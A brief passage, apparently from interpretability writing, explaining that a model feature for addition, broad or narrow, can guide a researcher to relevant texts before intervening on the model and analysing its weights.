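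A feature also has to meet a lower standard to help discover a process than to explain it. A broad feature for adding and a narrow one for adding prices would both lead a researcher to texts in which the model adds. The researcher can then intervene on the model and analyze its weights to work out how it adds.
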